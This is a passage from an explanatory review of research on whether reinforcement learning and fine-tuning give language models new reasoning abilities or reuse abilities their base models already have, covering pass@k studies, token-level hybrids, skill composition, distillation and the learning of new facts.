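where $s$ is one of a few states, each with its own rule for what comes next, and the model switches between states with certain probabilities. Some states corresponded to recognisable stages of reasoning, such as checking a result or stating the final answer.

In all four pairs of models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, the reasoning model's switches between states were less random than the base model's. The persistence named in the title was less consistent across pairs. The chance of staying in the same state rose from 0.70 to 0.82 in the Llama pair, but hardly changed in two of the three Qwen pairs. Each model wrote its own answers, so some of the difference may come from the text. Running both models on the same text, as Ward's group did, would help separate the effect of the text from that of the model.

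Rules fitted to a base model predicted the activity of the reasoning model trained from it about 25 percent less well than the reasoning model's own rules did. When the reasoning model's rules were used to predict the base model's activity, they did 17 percent worse than the base model's own. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that training builds on dynamics the base model already has.

They also tried to transfer the new dynamics to base models. Every 20 tokens, they nudged the base model's activity toward the state that the reasoning model would probably enter next. They tested this on problems that the base model had failed all eight times. With eight new attempts and the nudges, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 22 to 60 percent of these problems, depending on the benchmark, and Llama-3.1-8B 28 to 46 percent.

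The comparison with zero is misleading because the researchers chose problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. A model that solves a problem one time in ten will still fail eight times in a row with probability $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. Eight more attempts without nudges would then include a success 57 percent of the time. Random guessing also succeeds one time in ten on questions with ten options, as many in the MMLU-Pro benchmark have, and Llama solved only 28 percent of its MMLU-Pro problems with the nudges. The experiment needs a second round of attempts without nudges as its baseline, and another with nudges in random directions.

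The nudges also acted on the network's last layer, so they could influence later reasoning only by changing which token the model wrote next. Even a clear success therefore wouldn't show that the base model's internal dynamics had been reorganised.

### Many attempts at the same problem

The largest dispute about what fine-tuning can install concerns reinforcement learning that rewards a model for answers a program can check. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ per attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

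$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k .$$

A model can improve on one attempt and get worse on many. The numbers in this example, with two problems, are invented.

| Model | Success rate, problem A | Success rate, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256 steadily fell.

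Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time. Yue's group therefore read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For five of the six AIME problems they could judge, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. The results were similar for programming, where guessing hardly ever produces a program that passes all its tests.

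Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already in the base models. There is less evidence for this stronger claim. On one year's AIME, the base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model did. The trained model's answers were also fairly predictable from the base model's probabilities, but the researchers measured this on only two problems.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss to problems that the base model solves unreliably, since performance can hardly fall on problems it never solves. The paper proposes a way to prevent the loss but doesn't claim that the method produces new kinds of solution.

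### A few decisions in each answer

Zhang's October 2026 study examines which of the trained model's choices matter. The researchers used 120 AIME problems and two versions of Qwen3-4B, the base model and one they had trained with reinforcement learning. They also built a hybrid that compares the two models' most likely next tokens at every step. If the tokens differ, the hybrid writes the trained model's choice. Otherwise, it samples from the base model.

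| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead over the base model disappears at 256 attempts, as in Yue's results. The hybrid takes about 4 percent of its tokens from the trained model, yet it nearly matched that model's accuracy with one attempt and solved more problems than either model with 256. Its advantage over the base model at 256 attempts could be due to chance, but its advantage over the trained model was statistically significant. The trained model's narrower range of solutions therefore seems at least partly separable from the choices that make it more accurate.

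Simpler changes recovered much less of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised its accuracy from 10.0 to 13.2 percent, about a third of the full improvement. Inserting "Wait" according to a fixed rule lowered accuracy to 4.5 percent. In the successful hybrid answers Zhang and colleagues examined, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Backtracking evidently helps only in the right places, so much of what the model learns may be when to backtrack.

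The trained model chose about 4% of the hybrid's tokens. The hybrid's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model made about 250 choices in each one, which gave it many chances to supply knowledge that the base model lacks. One control would be to take the same share of tokens from a stronger model that wasn't trained from this base. If accuracy rose just as much, the success of sparse replacement would be weak evidence of what the base model already knew.

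The models in Yue's and Zhang's experiments have at most 32 billion weights, and Yue's group left open whether much more reinforcement learning would take a model beyond what its base model can do. Outside researchers can't run the same comparison on the strongest closed systems because their base models aren't public. So these results don't set a limit on what reinforcement learning can add to frontier models.

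### Longer training and easier first steps

One reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. They kept a KL penalty but periodically replaced its reference model with the current one, so the penalty no longer tied the model to its original starting point. They report that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it had. The starting model had already learned to reason by imitation, so the comparison isn't with an ordinary base model. Still, we would expect this result if the KL penalty and short training explain part of the apparent limit.

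Longer training does little for problems that a model practically never solves, because there are almost no correct answers to reward. If each answer has a one in 1,000 chance of being correct, eight answers to the same problem will all be wrong 99.2 percent of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this missing signal as why standard training doesn't extend the range of problems a model can solve, and argues that a curriculum can overcome it. This fits the niche idea well, since an intermediate task can make a distant skill learnable by first creating something closer to it.

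### Old skills in new combinations

A second reply is that reinforcement learning creates new skills by combining old ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training models on pairs of problems, joined so that the second requires the answer to the first, and then testing them on chains of three. A model with four billion weights averaged 69 percent on these chains, compared with 40 percent after reinforcement learning on single problems. A model with 30 billion weights averaged 78 percent, compared with 58 percent. These are averages over eight attempts, so they don't rule out that the base models could already solve the chains occasionally.

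Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than in training, and problems whose trees had shapes they hadn't practised, which suggests they were reusing the smaller calculations.

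The models learned balanced trees, such as $(8 - 2) \times (3 + 1)$, before deep, lopsided ones. They kept having trouble when the nested part was on the right, as in $9 - (8 \div (3 + 1))$. This may be because a model writes from left to right and has to commit to "9 −" before writing the rest of the calculation. If so, the way a model produces text limits which combinations it learns easily, even when it has already learned all the parts.

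*OMEGA* (2025) reports much less success. Models trained on two mathematical skills separately did well on each, often with accuracy above 69 percent, but usually failed on problems that required both. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

The results of OMEGA and *Composition-RL* probably differ because the training rewarded different things. OMEGA's training left out every problem that needed both skills, while the joined problems in *Composition-RL* rewarded models for passing a result from one skill to the next. Models may need to practise combining skills. Learning to combine them is closer to Anderson's redeployment than to the conversion of a circuit, because only the connection between the old skills is new.

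### Learning from a stronger model

Imitation can avoid the missing signal, because a teacher supplies solutions the student would almost never find by itself. Yue and colleagues compared a seven-billion-weight base model with a version already trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The fine-tuned model stayed well ahead as the number of attempts grew, and the researchers concluded that it had gained new patterns of reasoning. This is some of the best evidence that fine-tuning can extend a model's abilities.

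Such a model can still build a new behaviour partly from circuits it already had. The reasoning model in Ward's experiment, which also learned from DeepSeek-R1, used a direction that was present before fine-tuning.

However, imitation seems to weaken a model's other abilities more than reinforcement learning does. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions in different ways. One version imitated a larger model's detailed reasoning, and another received rewards for correct answers.

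| Model | Mathematics | Tasks that need little reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 27.7% | 45.7% |
| Imitation | 49.8% | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 53.2% |

The imitating model's internal activity and output probabilities also moved further from the base model's. This agrees with Shenfeld's finding that forgetting depends on how far a model's answers move.

The imitating model may still have some of the ability it appears to have lost. On one benchmark, made up mostly of yes-or-no questions about whether a text contains invented information, it scored 2.3 percent. Random answers would score about 50 percent, so the model was probably not answering in the expected form. Briefly retraining it to answer unrelated questions in that form would show how much of the ability survived.

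### New facts

Invented facts are the clearest case of installation, because no prompt can make a base model recall a fact it never encountered. Fine-tuning can teach such facts, but slowly. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a model on factual questions and varied how many of the answers were new to it. The model learned the new answers considerably more slowly than the familiar ones, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes about facts it had known before.

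Recycling predicts this difference in speed, because a familiar answer needs only a better route to the output, while an unfamiliar one needs a new association. The mistakes are harder to interpret. New associations may have damaged old ones, or the model may have learned to answer confidently without relying on what it knows. Patching from the original model, or measuring how quickly the model relearns the old answers, would help to show whether the old associations are damaged or intact but unused.

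A model may also learn a new fact in only one direction. Berglund and colleagues (*The Reversal Curse*, 2023) fine-tuned models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models then failed to answer who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Fine-tuning had linked the name to the description but not the reverse, even though the models had the language skills to understand both the statement and the question.
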